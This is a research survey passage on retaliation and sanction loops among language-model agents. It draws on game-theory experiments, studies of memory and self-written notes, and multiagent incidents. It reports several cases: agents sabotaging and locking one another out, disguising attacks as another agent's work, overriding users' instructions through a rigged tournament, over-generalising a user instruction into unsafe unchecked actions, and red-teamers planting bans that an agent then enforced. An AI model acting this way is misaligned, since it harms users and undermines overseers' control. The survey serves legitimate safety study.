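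Word counts are a crude measure, because "I no longer trust them" contains the cooperative word "trust". Agents that have stopped cooperating may also write less about cooperation, so the change in language may result from the defections. But in Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, training one model on forward-looking reasoning made it cooperate more, which suggests that the reasoning has some influence on cooperation.

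An agent may defect to punish its partner, to protect itself or to earn more, and in these games all three motives lead to the same move. In the public goods game, defecting also hurts the third player, who may have contributed every time. The experiment therefore shows that long histories can make agents withdraw cooperation, but not that they make agents impose more fines or suspensions. Agents that can impose sanctions without defecting might fine a defector and keep cooperating, or they might fine it and stop cooperating too. The strongest models of late 2026 may also behave differently, and none of them was among the seven tested.

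### People who could remember up to four encounters

Liu and colleagues compare their result with an experiment on people. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students in Beijing play 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs had the same proportions as Liu's. Each round, students were paired at random within groups of eight. The screen showed what the two had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 encounters, depending on the session. Students could not recognise their partners, so this history was all they could use to reciprocate.

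Cooperation fell to about 10% when students saw no history. It ended above 50% in the sessions with some history. It peaked at about 60% when students saw two past encounters, significantly higher than with none or four.

Longer memory had two opposite effects. Students who saw a longer unbroken record of cooperation were less likely to defect. But they also reacted more strongly to past defections than to past cooperation, and pairs whose visible history was all defection returned to cooperation less often when they saw two to four encounters than when they saw one. Ma and colleagues combined the two effects in a formula for the chance that a reciprocating player cooperates:

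P = (n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L)

L is the number of visible encounters and n is the number in which the partner cooperated. The estimates are 0.097 for α and 0.30 for σ. A partner with a perfect record receives cooperation 70% of the time at L = 1, 91% at L = 2 and 99% at L = 4. A partner who defected half the time receives it 80% of the time at L = 2 and 76% at L = 4. A longer record can also dilute a single defection, since the chance of cooperation is 89% after one defection in four encounters, compared with 80% after one in two.

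This agrees with the direction of Liu's results and with the finding that a long cooperative record helps. It only weakly supports the claim that long memory ruins cooperation, because four encounters are a short history and the decline after two was modest. Many of the steepest declines among language models came between 5 and 80 rounds.

### Memory that favours bad news

Designers can make an agent dwell on offences by changing which memories it retrieves. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, includes an exercise in which two baristas with matching personalities work for a moody café manager. One barista uses an ordinary system, which scores each memory by how recent, relevant and important it is. For the other, the score includes a fourth term for emotional strength:

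score = recency + relevance + importance + emotional strength

The fourth term runs from 0 to 1 for positive memories, but the system multiplies it by 1.5 for negative ones. The most hurtful insult therefore scores half a point more than the warmest compliment if the other terms are equal. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the bias produced measurable shifts in behaviour, but give no figures for the size of the effect.

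Even a small bias towards bad memories could greatly distort an agent's view when it retrieves only a few memories. Suppose the marketplace moderator has five good and five bad memories of a seller, all otherwise equal, and retrieves the top five. Without bias, it would usually retrieve a mixture, but any bias towards bad memories would make it retrieve all five bad ones, so an even record would look like a history of constant offences.

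### Notes that agents write for themselves

Liu's agents saw an exact list of moves. Agents that work for weeks usually rely on their own notes, which can do more harm than the full record. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested several recent Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In one experiment, users asked an agent to stop seeking confirmation during minor coding chores. The agent often recorded this as a general rule, and in later sessions agents took risky actions without checking. A language model rated 599 of the notes and judged 93% of them broader than the user's instruction. On tasks with a single decision, two of the models acted unsafely between 4 and 20 times as often with their own notes as with the raw transcript.

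Notes can also make an agent a harsher judge. In another experiment, users blamed a setback, such as a failed exam, on feedback that had missed errors. Agents wrote notes about this, and new sessions of the same models then assessed unrelated arguments. Without notes, the models found nonexistent flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments, but with them, four of the models did so in 46% to 65%. Notes written after users asked for kindness made agents more lenient. The experiment did not involve sanctions, but a moderator that wrote "be stricter with sellers" after one bad week might similarly find fault with innocent sellers.

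An agent's accumulated memories can affect its conduct as much as its assigned personality does. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let fifty agents with self-written memories socialise freely and ran the same world ten times. When they gave one agent another's memories, its behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's, a slightly larger effect than swapping personality descriptions had. The agents had no particular reason to quarrel, so the study doesn't show whether memories of conflict have more influence than others.

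In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes a sanction in the AI Village, where agents have worked together on shared goals for more than a year. The agents repeatedly compress their notes, which tends to preserve conclusions and lose doubts. During a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs, an agent called Claude Code had a technical failure and the others voted it out. The next day, an administrator explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

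The note recorded a second offence in place of an excuse that the administrator had confirmed. Kozobarich does not report whether the note led to harsher treatment later, and one incident cannot show how often this happens. But a later reader would have no reason to doubt the note. Marking old entries clearly might help, since *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports that models of every size it covers relied more on outdated notes when the notes had lost their labels.

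## Can an agent's own record of punishing make it punish more?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would show an agent its own past sanctions in some runs, hide them in others, and keep everything else the same. Related experiments make it plausible that some language models punish more when they see their own past sanctions, but none measures a, the strength of this feedback in the two-agent model.

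Several experiments came close to testing this but did not separate an agent's own acts from those of others. In Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, the prompt listed every player's past contributions and punishments in one block, so an agent saw the fines it had imposed alongside those it had received or witnessed. Liu and colleagues' invented histories likewise changed both players' moves together. Teo's agents saw no earlier rounds, and the only penalty in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment was removal, so neither experiment could show whether a record of penalties makes later ones harsher.

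One result suggests that the effect could be small. *NetworkGames* (2025) describes language-model agents with assigned personalities that play cooperation games with their neighbours in a network. Removing each pair's shared history from the prompt left cooperation at about 49%, while removing information about how the neighbours were behaving lowered it from about 45% to 25%. The history contained both partners' moves, so two opposite effects might have cancelled out, but history doesn't dominate behaviour in every game.

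An agent's own record of punishing could make it punish more in at least four ways. The agent might copy its past actions, treat a past penalty as proof of guilt, credit penalties with improvements that happened by chance, or learn in training to punish whatever its group punishes.

### Copying past actions

Many agents store each finished task together with what they did, then retrieve the most similar cases when a new task arrives. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, one that searched hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that classified network attacks. The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

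Experience-following also spreads mistakes. The hospital agent answered 39% of questions correctly when it stored only cases it had got right, 17% with a fixed set of 100 examples, and 13% when it stored everything it did. The driving agent's success rates under the same three conditions were 51%, 41% and 32%, while the network agent's results hardly differed between conditions. To test whether stored errors were responsible, the researchers replaced the driving agent's retrieved outputs with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and when the agent stored everything, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened over time.

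A moderator with this kind of memory would look up the cases most like the current one, and if most had ended in suspension, it would probably suspend again. This is often right, since similar cases deserve similar treatment, but it goes wrong when the earlier suspensions were mistakes.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, in which the researchers edited the models' histories. Each model had a dictionary that gave a number for each word. In each turn, it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varying the share that were wrong. They then measured whether, in turn 100, the model added the correct number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Accuracy fell as the share of past errors rose. Very large models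 such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an error-free history, but past errors lowered their accuracy too.

Models also repeat actions merely because they appear often in their history. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a task in which models chose among options with different rewards. When the researchers filled the history with up to 100 repetitions of one option, models tended to choose it again, even when the history also contained a better one. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn reward, reduced this tendency in a small model but did not remove it. A log full of suspensions might likewise make a moderator more likely to suspend a seller, even one it had never dealt with.

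But copying may be much weaker in models that reason before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues tested reasoning versions of Qwen3, past errors had no effect, even if every earlier answer was wrong. This is a serious objection, since the leading models of late 2026 also reason. But the researchers noticed that the models' reasoning never referred to their earlier answers. The test was an addition task, which doesn't require looking back, while a moderator dealing with a possible repeat offender has good reason to check the record. In Liu and colleagues' games, where agents did discuss the past, written reasoning reduced cooperation more often than it raised it.

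### Reading a penalty as proof of guilt

A moderator that reads "suspended three times" may conclude that the seller is dishonest. This is reasonable if each suspension was based on separate evidence. Suppose that 10% of sellers are habitual rule-breakers, and that a moderator without records would suspend 60% of rule-breakers and 20% of honest sellers. Each suspension then triples the odds that a seller is a rule-breaker. The odds start at 1 to 9, so the probability rises from 10% to 25% after one suspension, 50% after two and 75% after three.

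Now suppose the moderator issued the second and third suspensions only because it had read about the first, and would have done the same to any seller with a record. Those two suspensions add no information, so the true probability is still 25%. A moderator that counts suspensions without accounting for why it issued them will estimate the probability at 75%, which makes a fourth suspension more likely.

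Whether a rule has this problem depends on what it counts. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a defector's extra jail time is λ × k, where λ sets the severity and k is the player's number of past violations. The penalties get harsher only because the player keeps defecting. If k counted past penalties instead, any mistaken ones would also make later penalties harsher.

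A false label can harm an agent even without such a loop. In *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026), a simulated regulator punishes agents according to labels that it predicts from imperfect information. If it perceives agents that connect different parts of the network as dangerous, it can punish them at up to 1.8 times the usual rate, so a harmless agent with the wrong label could face the same increase.

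The evidence that language models make this mistake is indirect. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, notes attributing a setback to lenient feedback led models to find nonexistent flaws in sound arguments. Correcting a note may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent draws a faulty rule from its experience, acts on it, and then draws the same rule from the results. If someone deleted the note "this seller is a repeat offender" but left the suspensions it had caused, the moderator could easily write the same note again. Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded more often when they stored only what had happened and worked out new guidance for each task.

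A bad record can also be accurate. The agent that drew nearly all the sanctions in one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town studies kept committing crimes, so an enforcer that expected more crimes from it would have been right. In its reasoning, the agent treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. Dwelling on a bad record also doesn't always lead to harshness. Liu and colleagues found that some of the stronger models they tested mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning and still cooperated at high rates.

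### Giving penalties credit for good luck

Bad behaviour often improves after a penalty simply because it was unusually bad before. This is regression to the mean, which occurs whenever results depend partly on chance. Lane's *Regression Toward the Mean* illustrates this with a simulation of 25 people who each try to predict 12 coin flips. Most get between 5 and 8 right, and one gets 10. That person has no skill at predicting flips, so the best guess for their next attempt is 6.

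Suppose a seller makes ten deliveries a day, each with a 20% chance of being late for reasons outside its control, so it averages two late deliveries a day. The moderator fines the seller on any day with four or more, which happens about 12% of the time. Fined days average 4.3 late deliveries. The day after a fine averages the usual two, and the seller does better than on the fined day 90% of the time. If the moderator praises the seller after each day with no late deliveries, the seller does worse the next day 89% of the time. From its log, the moderator might conclude that fines work and praise backfires, although neither has any effect.

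People make the mistake of crediting punishment for improvements it didn't cause. *Regression to the Mean* retells a story by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. When he told flight instructors that praise teaches better than punishment, an experienced instructor objected that cadets usually did worse after praise and better after being shouted at. In a 1985 experiment by Paul Schaffner, participants played a teacher trying to get a pupil to arrive at school on time. They could praise or reprimand the pupil each day, but the arrival times had been fixed in advance. Most concluded that reprimands worked better than praise. *Punishment Without Cause* (Notz, Boschman and Bruning, 2001) tested the same idea in a field experiment in which subordinates' performance was entirely random, and found only partial support for it.

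*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closest to testing this in language models, though it used software tools rather than penalties. Each of its 256 invented scenarios gave an agent two tools, one that had worked in 80–93% of past runs and one that had worked in 50–70%. The researcher scripted which tool the agent chose and whether it worked. A model then wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson, the full record of both tools and the latest result before choosing a tool for the next run.

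When the better tool had failed by chance, the 11 models chose the worse one 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson and 0.4% of the time after reading an irrelevant note. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the lesson made almost no difference (0.4% compared with 0.3%). Qwen 3.8 Max switched to the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

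A penalty that happens to precede an improvement resembles the lucky success, which the models learned almost nothing from. This is evidence against the usual explanation, that an agent punishes more because it wrongly credits the penalty for the improvement. But a warning that happens to precede another offence resembles the unlucky failure. An agent could come to punish more by giving up on leniency after bad luck or by adopting harshness after good luck. If the result carries over to sanctions, the first is more likely.

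The effect could be larger or smaller in practice. It could be larger because Nakayashiki's models could see at least 180 past runs of each tool, while a moderator will rarely have such good statistics on warnings and fines. It could be smaller because some of the switching may have been sensible, since a tool that has just failed might still be broken. The effect was 4 percentage points when the record stated that failures were independent, and 18 points when it did not. It also depended on how the researcher asked for the lesson. Telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%.

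Language models also weigh the most recent outcome heavily. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compares their choices over 100 rounds with those of a hypothetical player who follows only the latest outcome. The models' choices matched that player's in 78% to 91% of decisions on average, and this recency bias was much stronger than in people. An agent with this bias could change its assessment of a seller after a single bad day.

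### Norms learned from sanctions

During training, an agent can also learn whom to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained groups of small neural networks from scratch by reinforcement learning. The agents could "zap" one another, and a public record showed who had zapped whom and in what circumstances. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a program that predicted whether the group would punish a given behaviour. Agents earned a bonus for zapping when their classifier predicted punishment, and lost twice as much for zapping when it didn't.

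In one of the two games, the agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so everyone gained if the group agreed on a colour. Half of the agents preferred red and half preferred green. With the classifier, the most common colour came to cover more than half of the field on average, and the agents earned more even after subtracting what they lost by being zapped. But some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and to punish those who planted nothing, their classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved, and further punishment kept the group planting it.

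The record included each agent's own zaps as well as everybody else's, so the group's past punishments could influence its later ones. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game but rose in the other game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the pollution game, earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that free-riding may have disappeared faster than zapping did, so agents were still zapping cooperators at random, and the classifiers learned to label cooperators as deserving punishment. If so, the agents' own record of accidental punishment would have created a norm of punishing cooperators. But the classifiers may instead have lost the ability to recognise free-riding once it became rare, and the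 experiment could not distinguish the two explanations.

The designers also rewarded these agents for punishing in line with the group, so the experiment does not show that a norm would become entrenched without that reward. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, gave no reward for conformity. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, gathered berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. An agent that ate it observed no effect for 100 steps, after which each berry it gathered was worth only 1 point.

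Some populations had no rules. In others, eating the poisonous berry changed an agent's colour, which the other agents could see. An agent that hit another with a punishing beam lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. If the target was marked by the colour change, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A third set of populations had both this rule and a "silly rule", which marked agents for eating a certain harmless berry.

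Learning to enforce the silly rule made the agents' punishment more accurate. Populations with both rules eventually ate fewer forbidden berries than those with only the useful rule, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. Some populations with only the useful rule relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but none with both rules did. The extra practice probably helped agents learn how to punish. Populations with both rules also had higher total earnings in the middle of training, though not at the end. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) similarly reports that simulated groups with many silly rules that imposed little burden were less likely to collapse when members wrongly lost confidence that others would punish.

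Punishment in Köster's populations first rose and then fell, as agents learned to avoid the forbidden berries. Punishing did not lead to more punishing, probably because the game decided who was guilty and agents always lost points for punishing an innocent one. Vinitsky's agents had no such outside check, since only past sanctions determined what counted as an offence. Hiding an agent's log would not change a norm learned in either way, because training has stored the norm in the network's weights.

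### People who killed bugs

There is some evidence that harming others makes it easier for people to do more harm. In *Killing Begets Killing* (2007), Martens and colleagues asked participants to drop live bugs into a modified coffee grinder. A hidden stopper kept the bugs away from the blades, and torn bits of paper made a convincing grinding noise, according to Improbable Research's *Dr. Martens’ Extermination Machine* (2012). Macmillan's *Does Killing Beget Killing?* reports that participants who started with five bugs went on to drop in more than others did, and attributes this to a wish to justify what they had already done.

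But an instruction to kill several bugs might also suggest that the experimenter approves of killing. In *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, Martens and Kosloff (2012) therefore gave everybody the same instructions and two 12-second killing tasks. Participants put more bugs into the grinder the second time, except those who knew that the killing was simulated, so practice alone can't explain the increase. No failed replication seems to have been published, but both researchers had worked on the original study, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

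The bugs had broken no norm and could not retaliate, so this is evidence about harm in general rather than punishment. If people escalate because they feel guilty or get used to something unpleasant, we have little reason to expect a language model to do the same. The experimenter's apparent approval, a problem for interpreting the results, may have a closer parallel in AI agents. An agent that finds a long list of suspensions in its log, none of them overturned, might reasonably infer that its operator wants more.

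### An experiment to isolate the loop

An experiment could put a language model and a scripted agent in a shared workspace where each can lock the other out for some number of hours. The script would keep the second agent's behaviour the same in every run. The experimenters would invent the history of lockouts, as Sinha and colleagues did, so that the record could not be harsh simply because the model was already harsh. In this history, each agent has locked the other out for 4 hours in each of the last five rounds. The scripted agent then commits a minor offence, and the model decides how long to lock it out.

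The model would see one of four versions of the history, which either show or hide the lockouts it imposed and either show or hide those it received. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Average lockout imposed | Lockouts received hidden | Lockouts received shown |
|---|---|---|
| Own lockouts hidden | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Own lockouts shown | 3.2 hours | 5.2 hours |

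The first cell gives u = 2 hours, the sanction for the offence itself. Showing the model its own lockouts of 4 hours a round adds 1.2 hours, so a = 1.2 / 4 = 0.3. Showing it the lockouts it received adds 2 hours, so b = 2 / 4 = 0.5. The gain is a + b = 0.8, which is below 1, so a quarrel would fade.

The fourth cell tests whether the two effects are additive. If the average there were 7 hours instead of 5.2, the two records together would add 5 hours, and the gain would be 5 / 4 = 1.25. A quarrel could then grow even though neither record seemed enough to cause this alone. Repeating the test with lockouts of 1, 2 and 8 hours would show whether the response has a threshold.

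Every version must describe all of the second agent's earlier offences, because otherwise hiding a lockout would also hide the reason for it. The experimenters should replace hidden entries with irrelevant text of the same length.

Further versions of the experiment could help identify the mechanism. If the model is just as harsh when the log attributes its lockouts to a different agent, it is probably treating them as evidence of guilt. If it is also harsher towards a newcomer with a clean record, copying is more likely. To test for false credit, the experimenters could toss a coin to decide whether the second agent's behaviour improves after each lockout. A learned norm would appear as a high u even with both records hidden. Comparing the model before and after training would show whether training had raised u.

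The basic experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Nakayashiki's experiment made about 124,000 requests to 11 models in one day for $543. With 1,000 decisions in each of the four cells, the basic experiment would need 44,000 requests for the same number of models. The experimenters could then replace the script with a second copy of the model and check whether quarrels between the two copies grow or fade as the estimates of a and b predict.

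## What happened when agents with real tools came into conflict?

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents sabotaged one another's work and locked one another out of a shared computer. No agent followed a script, so the results can't separate retaliation from the influence of an agent's own record. But they show how quickly agents with real tools can end up in a fight, and how much models differ in getting out of one.

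### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Each run involved three copies of the same Claude model, each working from its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held a program written in Python, and each agent had instructions to rewrite it in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

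The three orders were incompatible, so each agent would get in the others' way just by doing its job. Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others while protecting their own work, and the sabotage became more aggressive over time. Agents stopped one another's programs, wrote software to keep doing this automatically, and sometimes disguised their sabotage as another agent's work.

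Automation and disguise could both make a fight harder to stop. Automatic sabotage continues without further decisions, so the agent never reaches a point where it might choose not to retaliate. A disguised attack may lead the victim to retaliate against an agent that did nothing, which draws a third agent into the fight.

Some agents hesitated before going further. One, running Claude Mythos Preview, noted that it could cut off the others' access, which it called "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". But it still considered doing so to end the conflict, because the alternative might be an endless fight that left the system unusable.

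### Force, passivity or truce

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one refused to go on. It ended in a truce if all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter another way. The remaining runs ended without a resolution.

With Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours, while dozens with the two older models remained unresolved.

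The 98% figure overstates how restrained Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic observes that more capable models can take forceful action faster and are not necessarily better at coordinating. In a real company, even a short lockout could do damage before anyone reversed it.

Still, the reversals are encouraging. Agents that had lost their access were not well placed to hit back, so fear of retaliation is a poor explanation for why the winners gave up their advantage. The winners may have recognised the misunderstanding or expected a human to object.

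Agents often reached a truce by working out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. Looking back at its own attacks seems to have given this agent a reason to stop. In the two-agent model, that would make *a* negative, meaning that an agent's own record reduces its sanctions. The experiment can't confirm this, because no version hid the agents' past actions from them.

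Anthropic attributes the spirals in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to the models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. This is plausible, but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. A simple test would be to tell the agents at the start that the others had conflicting orders. If the older models then stopped fighting, misreading motives was probably the cause. If they fought just as hard, the conflicting orders were enough to cause the spirals.

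A truce doesn't get the work done either, because at most one of the three orders can be fulfilled. Asking a human to choose is a sensible response. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents instead held a tournament to see which programming language performed best, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. In one of these runs, the Rust agent proposed the contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents conceded. This was much better than sabotage, but the agents had settled a question among themselves that belonged to their users, on terms that favoured one of them.

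### How close was this to sanctioning?

The agents had never agreed on a norm, so they were not enforcing one. Stopping a rival's program also helped an agent finish its own task, whether or not it wanted to punish anyone. The sabotage therefore can't be used to estimate *b*, the strength of retaliation. The sabotage might have grown more aggressive because each agent responded with more harm than it had received, or because milder measures had failed to keep the agent's own program running.

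The conflict went through the same steps as a feud. An ambiguous act looked hostile, the victim retaliated, and the retaliation gave the other side real evidence of hostility. Feuds between people also start more easily when the two sides have grounds to disagree about what is fair. A moderator could make the same mistake by treating a seller's software fault as defiance and suspending the account.

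Using three copies of one model may have affected both the fights and the truces. Anthropic found in other experiments that agents running the same model tend to make the same choices. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. So if one copy tends to strike back, the other two probably do as well, and three copies of a model that favours compromise may reach a truce unusually easily. Mythos 5 might do worse against another company's agent that kept attacking.

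The researchers also created the conflict by giving the agents incompatible orders and not telling them about one another. The experiment is good evidence of what these models do in such a situation, but it provides little evidence of how often they will get into one.

### Towns where nobody punished crime

Agents in simulated towns run by the company Emergence AI came closer to punishing one another, because some named the offence they were avenging. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns of ten agents each, which ran for up to 15 days with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

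The agents had plenty of opportunity to hold grudges. They kept a log of events, a diary and a label for their relationship with each other agent, and every prompt listed these relationships, including "tensions". They could file complaints at a police station, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that these had no effect. A victim had to persuade 70% of the town to vote for a sanction, take revenge itself or put up with the crime.

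Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's announcement of the study, gives the number of crimes in one representative run of each town.

| Model in the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 (in about 4 days) | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

These numbers are rough. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes in the mixed town, not 352, and they attribute 28 fires to one arsonist in one part of their paper and 56 in another. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude from the logs that agents apparently died because they ran out of energy, which they had to keep buying, so the deaths don't measure violence.

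The Grok town provides the clearest example of a retaliation loop. On the first evening, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor and said "Pay for that." Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor over unpaid taxes, which resembles a sanction, and then stole its credits, the town's currency. Anchor called Flora a thief and threatened a bounty unless Flora repaid double the amount. Akkil and colleagues report that such chains continued for the rest of the run, but they don't say what share of the crimes were retaliation.

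The prompts encouraged some of this. They told agents they could gain influence by asserting "social dominance" through acts such as punching and threats, but also called violence criminal. Anchor's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and an agent with the same role committed most of the crimes in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' later version of the town. But the Claude agents committed no crimes with the same prompts and roles, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation.

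A town without crime shows little about how its agents respond to crime. Kade, a Claude agent, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent in the role of Flora repeatedly set fire to buildings, including Kade's home and the library, twice each. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora, listing these fires and 27 burned buildings in all, and then stole from Flora twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

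Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, a shift in an agent's conduct towards the norms of those around it. But revenge explains it at least as well, because all three violations were aimed at the agent that had burned down Kade's home. Kade tolerated a lot before responding, so a short test would have shown no retaliation. Its response didn't stop the fires. Flora burned 3 buildings on day 4 and 12 on day 12.

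The Grok agents committed far fewer violations in the mixed town, where violations made up 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the Grok town. In the two-agent model, a quarrel can fade if just one side is restrained enough, which may be one reason for the drop. But the comparison is unfair because Grok filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and Gemini ran Anchor and Flora, two of the three agents who fought on that first evening in the Grok town.

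Crime in the mixed town also levelled off after a steep rise. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but Emergence AI reports that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. With only three agents left, there were fewer possible offenders and victims.

Emergence AI has released the action logs, and fitting the models that researchers have used for gang violence to these logs could give rough estimates of *b* and *a*. As with gangs, a standing hostility could be mistaken for feedback, and here the prompts supplied some of the hostility. Emergence AI says that its findings are not causal claims about the AI models.

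### Accusations that spread between agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied how agents with lasting memory behave around real people. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, a chat server and memory files, and they could edit their memory files and operating instructions. The aim was to find out which failures were possible, so the cases do not show how common they are.

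In one case, a researcher asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was trying to manipulate them both. Mira agreed and announced that it would also refuse such requests from her. Doug's suspicion was reasonable, since the participants were there to test the agents' defences. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry about the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have kept to it.

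Agents can also pass on false accusations. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as the owner of an agent called Ash told it that someone was planning to harm him and others, and ordered it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed all its contacts and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Within minutes, lab members were asking about the message. Ash was following what it took to be its owner's orders, so this is not evidence that agents spread accusations on their own initiative. Shapira and colleagues did not report anyone penalising the accused person.

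Another researcher did get Ash to impose penalties based on a written record. He persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and store a link to it in memory. He could still edit the document, and he later added a table of banned members with invented reasons, such as violence. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed the members, including some of the researchers. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

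This supports the worry that an agent may treat an entry in a record as proof of guilt. But somebody else had written the entries, and Ash also had a direct request to act on them. Nobody tested whether Ash would become harsher after reading bans it had added to the table itself, which is what an own-record loop would require.

One agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel and thought a second copy of itself had written them. It then began posting its source code so that the two could compare. A moderator that made this mistake could read its own past suspensions as another moderator's independent judgement, which could make the own-record loop harder to notice.

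## Which strategies and rules stop a cycle of retaliation?

Some of the Claude agents that sabotaged one another ended their fights with apologies and truces, but nothing guaranteed that they would. Game theorists have looked for strategies that end a quarrel even if neither side explains itself, and groups can adopt rules that limit how their members punish. In the two-agent model, these strategies and rules work by lowering new provocation (u), the response to sanctions received (b) or the influence of an agent's own record (a). Many of them also make punishment a weaker deterrent, so a group has to decide how far to limit it.

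### How much can a player forgive?

Generous tit-for-tat avoids the endless retaliation that one mistake causes between two tit-for-tat players, because it lets some defections pass. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability g. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Prisoner's Dilemma* gives this probability as

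g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. With the common values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the player forgives one defection in three.

Each term prevents one way of exploiting the generous player. A player who defects once and then cooperates again gains T − R = 2 points. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the defector then loses R − S = 3 points. The defector has no net gain on average if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. A player who defects every round gets 5 points when the generous player forgives and 1 point otherwise, or 1 + 4g on average. This is no more than the 3 points from steady cooperation if g is at most 1/2.

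These limits assume that the game goes on indefinitely. If there is a 20% chance after each round that the players never meet again, the expected loss from retaliation falls to 0.8 × 3(1 − g), and the safe rate of forgiveness drops from one third to one sixth. An agent can therefore safely forgive a regular partner more often than one it is unlikely to meet again.

In the two-agent model, forgiving a third of defections lowers b from 1 to 2/3. One mistake then leads to two retaliations on average before the cycle ends. If each player errs 1% of the time, two players who forgive at this rate cooperate about 97% of the time in the long run, compared with 50% for two tit-for-tat players.

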